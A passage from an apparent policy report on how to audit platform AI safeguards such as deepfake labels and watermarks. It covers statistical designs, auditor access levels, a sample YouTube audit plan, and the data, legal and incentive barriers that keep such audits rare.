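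The error rates must also apply to the material in the audit. A detector tested on holiday photographs may behave differently on retouched product pictures. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses such error rates to correct an AI classifier's output, acknowledges that it had to assume they carried over to a group missing from its validation sample. The same study shows how to combine the uncertainty from sampling and from the error rates in one interval. A computer repeatedly draws new samples of whole clusters (papers in that study, advertisers here), redraws the error rates from the validation results, and applies the correction. The middle 95% of the corrected estimates form the interval.

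More elaborate models allow for conditions that vary across the sample. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) treats a detector's score as a noisy measurement and estimates the detector's error rates and the share of AI text together. It then adjusts the results to match the make-up of the target set of web pages.

Detector errors also distort measured labelling rates. Suppose a platform labels 33% of AI-generated posts and no genuine ones. If 31% of the posts in an audit are genuine posts that the detector wrongly flagged, auditors will find labels on only 23% and understate the platform's labelling rate.

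### Measuring what the safeguard changed

To find out whether labels change what people believe or do, the auditor needs an estimate of what would have happened without them.

In *random withholding*, the platform hides the label from a random group of viewers and compares them with everyone else. Because chance decides who sees the label, a large difference in sharing or belief must come from the label. Small effects require large groups. To detect a fall in sharing from 5% of viewers to 4.5% with 80% probability, the platform needs about 28,000 viewers in each group.

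The design fails if the label influences people who can't see it. Viewers who see it may write "this is AI" in the comments, where the other group reads it, and the measured effect will be too small. Assigning whole communities to one group or the other reduces this problem but requires far more people. A platform also can't withhold a label that the law requires. It could still assign viewers at random to two lawful versions of the label, such as a small one and a large one, though this would show only which version works better.

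In a *staggered rollout*, the platform introduces the safeguard in one country after another, ideally in random order, and the auditor compares countries that have it with those still waiting. If the platform starts where the problem is worst, or where its staff are best prepared, the countries may differ for reasons unrelated to the safeguard. Posts that cross borders and people who change their behaviour before the start date can also distort the comparison. The auditor can make this comparison only until the last country gets the safeguard.

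Effects that grow over time can also mislead the auditor. Suppose labels reduce sharing by two points in their first month and another two in their second. Belgium gets them in March and Austria in April. In April, sharing falls by two points in both countries, so an auditor who uses Belgium as the comparison for Austria will find no effect. The auditor should compare Austria only with countries that don't have labels yet.

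*Difference-in-differences.* If nobody randomised anything, the auditor can compare the change in a group that got the safeguard with the change in a group that didn't, as the Kickstarter study did with AI projects and other projects:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose a platform starts labelling deepfakes, and the percentage of viewers who share the deepfakes they see falls from 12% to 9%. Over the same period, the figure falls from 10% to 9% on a platform without labels. The estimated effect of the labels is (9 − 12) − (9 − 10) = −2 percentage points.

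This relies on the parallel-trends assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the safeguard. Similar trends in earlier years support the assumption but can't prove it, because something else may have affected one group just as the safeguard began. The assumption can also hold for proportional changes but fail for changes in percentage points. Suppose sharing would have halved on both platforms anyway, from 20% to 10% on the one with the safeguard and from 10% to 5% on the other. The formula then gives an effect of −5 points for a safeguard that did nothing. An auditor can run the same calculation on places or periods without the safeguard, where the result should be close to zero. Such a check undermined the famous result on restaurant hygiene grades.

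The design also fails when a restriction displaces abuse to the comparison site. If a restriction removes 200 abusive images a day from one site and 100 of them move to the comparison site, the formula gives a reduction of 300 a day, when the real reduction is 100. An auditor who suspects displacement should choose a comparison group that users are unlikely to move to and also track the total across both sites.

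Where a company deploys a safeguard affects whether an auditor can compare regions with and without it. OpenAI limited its text watermark in ChatGPT to the European Union, so users elsewhere could serve as a comparison group. Anthropic applied its watermark worldwide, which leaves no region without it.

### Levels of access

Much of the evidence on safeguards comes from people with no more access than an ordinary user. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a meaningful audit requires at least the freedom to submit any input and see the output, and evidence gathered this way can be attributed to the system with more certainty than evidence from documents or code. This evidence reveals little about a developer's intentions or internal practices.

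Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits with confidential access. They designed the levels for claims about the safety and security of the most advanced AI systems. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Examples of access | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the system, with filters on or off; some interviews and internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
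| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, past incidents, decision records; power to remove every mitigation | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
| 3, high | Several years; up to several million dollars a year | Every system and process, with continuous monitoring | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous; up to several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

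In January 2026 they considered only the first level achievable immediately. They expected the second to become achievable later that year and called the timing of the other two uncertain.

An audit of AI labels would gain most from the two lower levels. With direct access to a platform's detection system, an auditor could test tens of thousands of files without posting any of them. With access to its logs, an auditor could draw a random sample from all uploads, including those the platform removed or never recommended. The auditor would still need to post some files publicly to confirm that users encounter the same system.

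Public data can't yet replace an audit. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to submit their moderation decisions to a public database. In *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), Rijsbosch and colleagues used this database to compare labelling of synthetic media with removal and other restrictions, but found that it had no filter for labelling decisions. Of the four platforms they studied, only Instagram supplied data that allowed a meaningful breakdown, and it had removed or demoted 99.97% of the items tagged as synthetic media. The platforms' research interfaces also left out AI labels, so the researchers had to collect them from the platforms' sites.

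When auditors get confidential access, both users and companies need protection. Rao and colleagues note that timestamps and details of activity can help identify people even in records without names. Brundage and colleagues suggest secure rooms or computers where auditors can examine sensitive material without taking it away. The company should not be able to watch the tests there, so that it can't prepare for the next ones. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw a negative conclusion rather than leave the question unanswered.

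### Limits on planting deceptive content

Realistic test content can deceive people who come across it. Rijsbosch and colleagues limited this risk by uploading only generic scenes of pedestrians and deleting them after 24 hours. An auditor should also avoid false claims about elections, health or emergencies, and should use a real person's likeness only with consent. Some tests are never acceptable, such as generating sexual images of children.

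Tests that use only harmless content may not show how well a platform detects harmful content. A platform may look harder for fakes of politicians than for fakes of imaginary pedestrians, and a test with pedestrians would miss this. Auditors can sample existing political deepfakes to avoid circulating new ones. If an auditor needs to plant deepfakes, the platform can provide a closed copy of its upload system for the test.

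Planting test content may also break a platform's rules. YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI content, but testers can't tick the disclosure box if they want to know whether YouTube detects the content on its own. They should get ethical and legal review first, keep the number of views low, and reveal the test when it ends. Asking the platform for permission is safer legally but could lead it to treat the test account differently. One compromise is to get general permission for a long period without telling the platform the test dates or accounts.

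### Reply, publication and repetition

Before publication, the company should see the findings and have a fixed time to correct factual errors and supply missing context. Brundage and colleagues recommend recording the company's objections and the auditor's answers, but leaving the conclusions to the auditor. The company's reply can substantially change how a finding is interpreted, for example if it shows that half of the unlabelled posts in a sample came from a country where the label had not yet launched.

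The published report should state what the auditor excluded and why, who paid for the work, and how much access the auditor had. Other researchers need the prompts, dates, account settings, annotation rules and item-level results to repeat the test. The auditor should hold back some test files, because a company could tune its system to recognise published ones without improving on anything else.

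An audit's conclusions should also expire. Brundage and colleagues propose that a conclusion lapse when the conditions behind it change, for instance when a company releases a new model or alters a filter. They suggest continuous automated checks for behaviour that changes quickly, reviews after major events, and a deeper review once or twice a year of matters that change more slowly, such as governance. Each new audit should rerun part of the old test unchanged, so that people can tell whether a higher score comes from a better safeguard or a different method.

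### A one-page audit plan

The plan below would test YouTube's May 2026 promise to put a label on the video itself when a Short contains photorealistic content that AI has generated or meaningfully altered.

| Element | Plan |
|---|---|
| Claims | Within 24 hours, YouTube puts a visible label on at least 90% of photorealistic AI clips uploaded in their original form, and on fewer than 1% of genuine clips. The auditor chose both thresholds because YouTube gave none. |
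| Planted AI clips | 20 harmless clips from each of 20 generators, five of which add no machine-readable mark. Post a random half of each generator's clips in original form and screen-record the other half first. |
| Genuine clips | 400 clips that the team filmed, 100 of them with ordinary edits. |
| Real posts | 3,200 Shorts from risk-related searches, after a pilot of 300 to check how common deepfakes are. Two annotators judge each without seeing its label. |
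| Effect on viewers | Volunteers install a browser extension that hides AI labels for a random half of them. Ask whether the events in a labelled deepfake really happened, and continue until 1,600 people in each group have answered. |
| Analysis | Wilson intervals for genuine clips and real posts; resampling by generator for planted AI clips; separate results for marked and unmarked generators. |
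| Decision rule | Accept a claim if the whole 95% interval is on the right side of its threshold, reject it if the whole interval is on the wrong side, and otherwise call the result undecided. |
| Protection | Ethical and legal review; no real people without consent; delete planted clips after 24 hours; tell volunteers immediately afterwards which videos were fake. |
| Reply and publication | Two weeks for YouTube to respond. Publish everything except a quarter of the test clips. |
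| Repetition | After six months, or sooner if YouTube changes its detection system. |

If the 200 clips in original form were independent, YouTube would have to label at least 189 to establish the 90% claim, and labeling 171 or fewer would refute it. Grouping by generator will widen the undecided range between those numbers. The 400 genuine clips can support the second claim only if none gets a label. The viewer groups are large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in belief from 50% to 45%.

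If YouTube labels the original clips but not the screen-recorded ones, its system depends on marks that anyone can remove, and better metadata support won't help. If it labels both kinds of planted clip but few of the real deepfakes, the planted clips were probably too easy to detect. If labels are common but both groups of viewers believe the videos equally, YouTube should change the design or wording of the label before spending more on detection.

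## Why these audits are rarely done

Nobody appears to have published a systematic review of audits of AI safeguards in use, so the numbers in the table include only known examples and are minimums. They cover independent tests published from 2024 to early December 2026, and each separately published round of testing counts as one test.

| Safeguard | Known tests | Mostly run by | Closest any came to measuring harm |
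|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels on platforms | 13 | Non-profits, academics, journalists | Likes and pledges of money |
| Watermarks, credentials and detectors | 4 | Academics, journalists | Nothing |
| Usage policies and pledges | 7 | Campaign groups, academics, journalists | Wrong answers to voters |
| Restrictions after public harm | 4 | Academics, journalists, a non-profit | Number of abusive images and posts |
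| Disclosure laws | 5 | Academics, a public auditor | Nothing |

Tests of whether a safeguard is present are therefore fairly common, at least for labels on the largest platforms, but tests of what safeguards change are rare. Only three of the 33 estimated what would have happened without the safeguard: the studies of TikTok's and Kickstarter's disclosure rules, and the one on whether sexual deepfakes moved to other sites. None of the three measured whether fewer people were deceived. The New York State Comptroller was the only public body to publish a test. Ofcom has researched Grok within X but has not released the results.

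Reviews of neighbouring fields show the same pattern. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) screened 4,259 documents for AI audits that looked beyond the model to the system around it. It found 58, about two-thirds of which proposed an audit method rather than applying an existing one. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) examined 791 measures from AI ethics research, of which 57% assess the model. Davis and colleagues report that only 3% assess the full system.

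Audits are even rarer outside the richest countries. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports 234 documented public-sector AI systems in Latin America and the Caribbean, with almost no evaluation of them.

### Data that platforms withhold

Large platforms offer researchers interfaces for downloading public posts. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, checked what these interfaces leave out. They set up one automated account on Instagram and one on TikTok, recorded more than 4,000 posts that the feeds showed during the 2024 US and 2025 German election campaigns, and looked for the same posts through the interfaces. They could retrieve about half of the Instagram posts and three-quarters of the TikTok posts.

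The Instagram figure is out of date. For much of the study, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which excluded 49% of the posts in the feed. Meta has since lowered the threshold to 100 followers, which would exclude about 2.5%.

The missing label data is a more serious obstacle. For one Instagram post, Meta sent 236 pieces of information to the user's browser but only 100 through the research interface. Some of the missing fields have names that suggest AI detection, but Meta doesn't document them.

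Deleted posts also distort the results. By early March 2025, 23% of the TikTok posts that Bekavac and Mayer had recorded since January were no longer available. Among political posts, the share was 46%. Suppose a platform hosts 100 deepfakes and labels 40 of them, and 30 of the unlabelled ones then disappear. A researcher who checks later will find labels on 40 of the remaining 70, or 57%, and may overestimate how many of the deepfakes shown to viewers were labelled.

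The EU's public database of moderation decisions doesn't fill the gap. Marie-Therese Sekwenz's *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* found 153 million entries tagged as synthetic media between September 2023 and April 2026. Platforms had removed the content in 130 million cases, demoted it in 19 million and labelled it in 1.4 million. But Meta alone reported about 690 million labelled items on Facebook and Instagram in 29 days of October 2024. Meta's count is worldwide, but the difference is so large that the database must omit nearly all labels.

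Harms from chatbots can develop over weeks of conversation. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that simulated users may never trigger the harms that real users experience. To test a safeguard against such harms, an auditor would need real conversations, which are among the most private data a company holds.

### Legal risk to testers

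Testers often have to break a platform's rules, for instance by opening fake accounts or collecting pages automatically. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* describes independent platform research before the EU law as a legal grey zone with a risk of retaliation. Researchers told a European Digital Media Observatory workshop that applying for official access to platform data also exposed them to significant liability and fines (EDMO, 2024). Some platforms also require researchers to submit drafts before publication, which lets the company being studied press for changes.

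Nobody knows how many tests these risks have prevented, because people don't publish tests they decided not to run. The clearest evidence of deterrence concerns child sexual abuse material, which US law forbids people to generate even for safety testing. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, report that some developers avoid testing for it entirely and others test harmless substitutes. In their own substitute experiment, they trained an image model on separate pictures of blond people and of people with glasses, and it could then produce blond people with glasses. The result suggests that a model could combine innocent pictures of children with adult pornography, but it doesn't show whether any company's filter would stop it.

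### No baseline, and products that keep changing

The Kickstarter study was possible because the site's old projects and the money they raised were still on record. There is no comparable record of how many people deepfakes deceived before platforms introduced labels, so an auditor who measures deception today has no 2023 figure to compare it with.

Platforms' data rules now make it harder to build a before-and-after record. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything no longer available through its research interface. A researcher who collected unlabelled deepfakes in January as a baseline would have to delete some of them before measuring again in June.

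The products also change faster than researchers can publish. Bekavac and Mayer started collecting data in July 2024 and presented their results in June 2026, and Meta changed its follower threshold twice in between. Google changed how its AI search answered voters' questions while researchers were still testing it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Journalists can publish faster than academics, which may be one reason they have run so many of the label tests.

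### Missing standards and weak mandates

Existing audits are hard to combine. Rijsbosch and colleagues could not aggregate earlier label audits because those audits used different samples, periods, platforms and definitions of what needs a label. Because there is no accepted test, a platform can dismiss an unfavourable result as a product of the method.

A regulator could choose one test and repeat it, but a regulator's job is mostly to check compliance, and New York's did little checking under its hiring law. Neither Article 50 of the EU AI Act nor the California AI Transparency Act requires anyone to measure deception. Regulators with more staff would probably find more missing labels, but they would still have no duty to find out whether the labels work.

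### NIST's catalogue of barriers

The fullest list of obstacles comes from a NIST report by Rao and colleagues. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal agencies, one for invited outside experts and one for members of NIST's AI Consortium. They took notes but did not record the sessions. Two reviewers sorted participants' statements and excerpts from 87 papers by theme. The report gives total attendance as more than 250, but its figures for the three workshops add up to 216.

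They found five groups of barriers that apply to every kind of monitoring.

| Group | Barriers and gaps |
|---|---|
| Methods and tools | No trusted guidelines; results vary between runs and uses; monitoring can infringe privacy and security |
| Visibility | Outsiders can't see how models work or what data they use; little sharing of information |
| Pace of change | New releases outrun both standards and human reviewers |
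| Incentives and culture | Competitive pressure; little priority for openness; slow internal approvals |
| Resources | Cost of staff and computing; shortage of qualified people |

One barrier to checking that a system still works as intended is the lack of reliable correct answers to test against. Compliance is also hard to monitor, in part because many organisations don't track violations of their own terms of service.

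The catalogue is good evidence that practitioners face these obstacles, but it doesn't rank them or estimate how many evaluations each one prevented. It also covers monitoring of AI systems in general, much of which companies do themselves. This may be why legal risk to outside testers, which matters a lot for independent audits, isn't one of its main headings.

### What a company gains by testing

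Companies get credit for a safeguard when they announce it. A later evaluation adds little to a company's reputation if the safeguard works, because the public already assumed it did, but makes news if the safeguard failed. Suppose a good result gains the company one point of reputation and a bad one loses it five. The company can then expect to gain from publishing an evaluation only if it is more than 83% (5/6) sure the result will be good, so a company that is 80% sure its safeguard works would do better not to publish.

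For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten representatives of companies and non-profits that build AI models. One said that evaluations are often run only if they support product adoption, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies avoid reporting environmental costs because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". The researchers also scored published evaluations for detail on a scale from 0 to 3. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party reports averaged 2.64. The interviews and scores concern social impacts, such as bias and energy use, so they are only indirect evidence about safeguards.

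*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 4% of papers from five leading AI companies dealt with high-stakes issues in deployed systems, such as misinformation or medical use. The paper attributes this partly to commercial incentives. But the share was just 6% at six leading US universities, which don't have products to protect. Lack of access to data, which the paper also describes, better explains the universities' low share.

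The incentive argument also explains why tests go unpublished better than it explains why they are never run. A company can test in private at no risk to its reputation and release only the good results. This pattern fits Meta's research on parental supervision, which became known through the press, and the New York bias audits that clients paid for but never posted. Companies may therefore know much more about their safeguards than they have published.

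Several companies have published evaluations, some of them unflattering, so it is wrong to claim that companies publish only good news. Microsoft criticised a standard it had co-founded, and OpenAI acknowledged the limitations of its text watermark when announcing it.

Google ran a controlled experiment on 20 million Gemini responses, which shows that a company can test a safeguard at scale. But Google tested only whether the watermark made users less satisfied. No company seems to have published an experiment of that quality on whether a watermark or label protected anyone.

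Outside testers have their own incentives to report failures. A journalist gets a better story from a platform that misses two-thirds of AI images than from one that catches them all, and a company that sells detection software benefits from alarming results. If reassuring results are less likely to be published, the published record makes safeguards look worse than they are.

### The comparison with drug regulation

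Drug regulators face a similar problem, since a medicine can do well in trials and perform worse in ordinary use. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can order a manufacturer to run safety studies after approval.

The closest parallel is the FDA's accelerated approval, which lets some drugs for serious diseases onto the market because they improve a substitute measure, such as tumour size, that is likely to predict longer or better lives. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if they don't. The share of deepfakes with a label is also a substitute measure. It probably has some connection with how many people are deceived, but no one is required to test whether labelling reduces that number.

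The power to order studies doesn't ensure that they are finished on time. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had incomplete confirmatory trials, and that about a third of those 104 had a trial past its original completion date. Companies could keep selling the drugs in the meantime. Congress responded that December by letting the FDA require that a trial be under way before granting accelerated approval.

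Regulators should arrange the evaluation of an AI safeguard before launch, when the company still wants something from them. But companies don't need approval to launch most safeguards, such as labels and watermarks. AI products also change far more often than drugs do, so a five-year trial of a label would describe a product that no longer existed.

### Researcher access in the EU

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. This right covers public data, and Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that it includes automated collection, which lets researchers see what platforms actually show people. Such collection revealed, for example, that TikTok's research interface returned an unrepresentative sample with too many videos uploaded on Saturdays. Since October 2025, vetted researchers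 have also been able to apply for data that isn't public, such as who was shown a post.

Researchers have a right to access platform data, but using it is difficult. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), which includes interviews with 19 researchers, found significant problems with access. Democracy Reporting International's *Overview of Platform Data Access Mechanisms (2025)* found progress at some platforms and significant barriers at others. The European Commission has fined X 120 million euros, partly for giving researchers poor access to data. By January 2026, it had also preliminarily found Meta and TikTok in breach.

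Better enforcement won't remove some of the law's limits. *Seeing in the dark* (Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale, 2026) explains that vetted access is only for research on systemic risks in the EU. A study of political deepfakes should qualify, but a study of false labels on holiday photographs might not. An AI company that runs no very large platform or search engine has no duty under Article 40, so researchers can't use the article to check a watermark claim they have no other way to verify. Researchers who want to measure belief also still have to ask viewers, because even complete platform data shows what a system did and not how it affected people (Tech Policy Press, *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See*).

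The main objection to wider access is privacy, which is a serious concern for private messages and individual viewing histories but hardly applies to AI labels. Every viewer of a public post can already see its label, so adding a label field to the research interface would reveal nothing new about the poster. It also wouldn't help anyone evade detection if platforms left out the detector's score. Rijsbosch and colleagues recommend that platforms share more label signals with auditors and report labelling decisions in the EU database in a standard form. This would probably be the most cost-effective remedy.

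### Legal protection for good-faith testing

Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour for good-faith safety research and auditing, a rule that would protect auditors from legal action if they follow established best practices. A platform could then no longer sue or ban a researcher for opening test accounts, as long as the researcher posted harmless content, deleted it promptly and protected any personal data.

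Strauss and colleagues argue that companies may need protection too, because data about how their products behave could be used against them in court. This is harder to justify, because victims would lose compensation if a company could avoid liability for a harm by disclosing it. A narrower rule could protect the act of sharing data with an auditor but leave the company liable for the harm itself.

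Criminals could pose as researchers to exploit an open safe harbour, so having one for the most dangerous material would be a mistake. Kale and colleagues instead want vetted institutions to have limited, secure ways to test whether models can produce child sexual abuse material. General protection for AI testers still seems to be only a proposal in the United States and the EU, apart from the rights that Article 40 gives researchers.

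### Evaluation clauses and independent funding

A legislature could write the evaluation into the law that creates the safeguard. The clause would name the outcome to be measured and the evaluator, fund a baseline measurement before the law takes effect, and set a date for publishing the result. To avoid the delays seen with drugs, it could also make part of the law expire unless the evaluation is published. A company that disliked the law could then delay the evaluation by withholding data, so the clause would have to let the evaluator demand that data.

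The best time to measure a baseline for Article 50 has passed, but deployers don't have to label deepfakes they published before 2 August 2026, so researchers can still use some older material for comparison. In early December, researchers had less than a month to measure how many people recognise deepfakes on large platforms before those platforms' duties begin in California.

Governments can also require audits as customers, and Brundage and colleagues recommend doing so for the most advanced AI systems that public bodies buy. This doesn't need a new law, but it only works for products that governments want.

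Audits also need someone to pay for them, and an auditor who depends on the audited company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues call for alternatives to this arrangement and for a body that audits the auditors. If an independent body distributed the money from a levy on large AI companies, those companies would pay for audits without choosing the auditors. A flat levy would burden small firms most, so the charge should rise with the number of users.

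Cost is a weak reason for skipping the simplest tests. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested four platforms with 17 files. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* describes cheap, light assessments of 13 AI systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region that found problems early enough for developers to fix them. The developers were willing to take part but received no reward for it. Studies of belief or behaviour cost much more because they need thousands of participants, and independent funding would have to cover these studies first.
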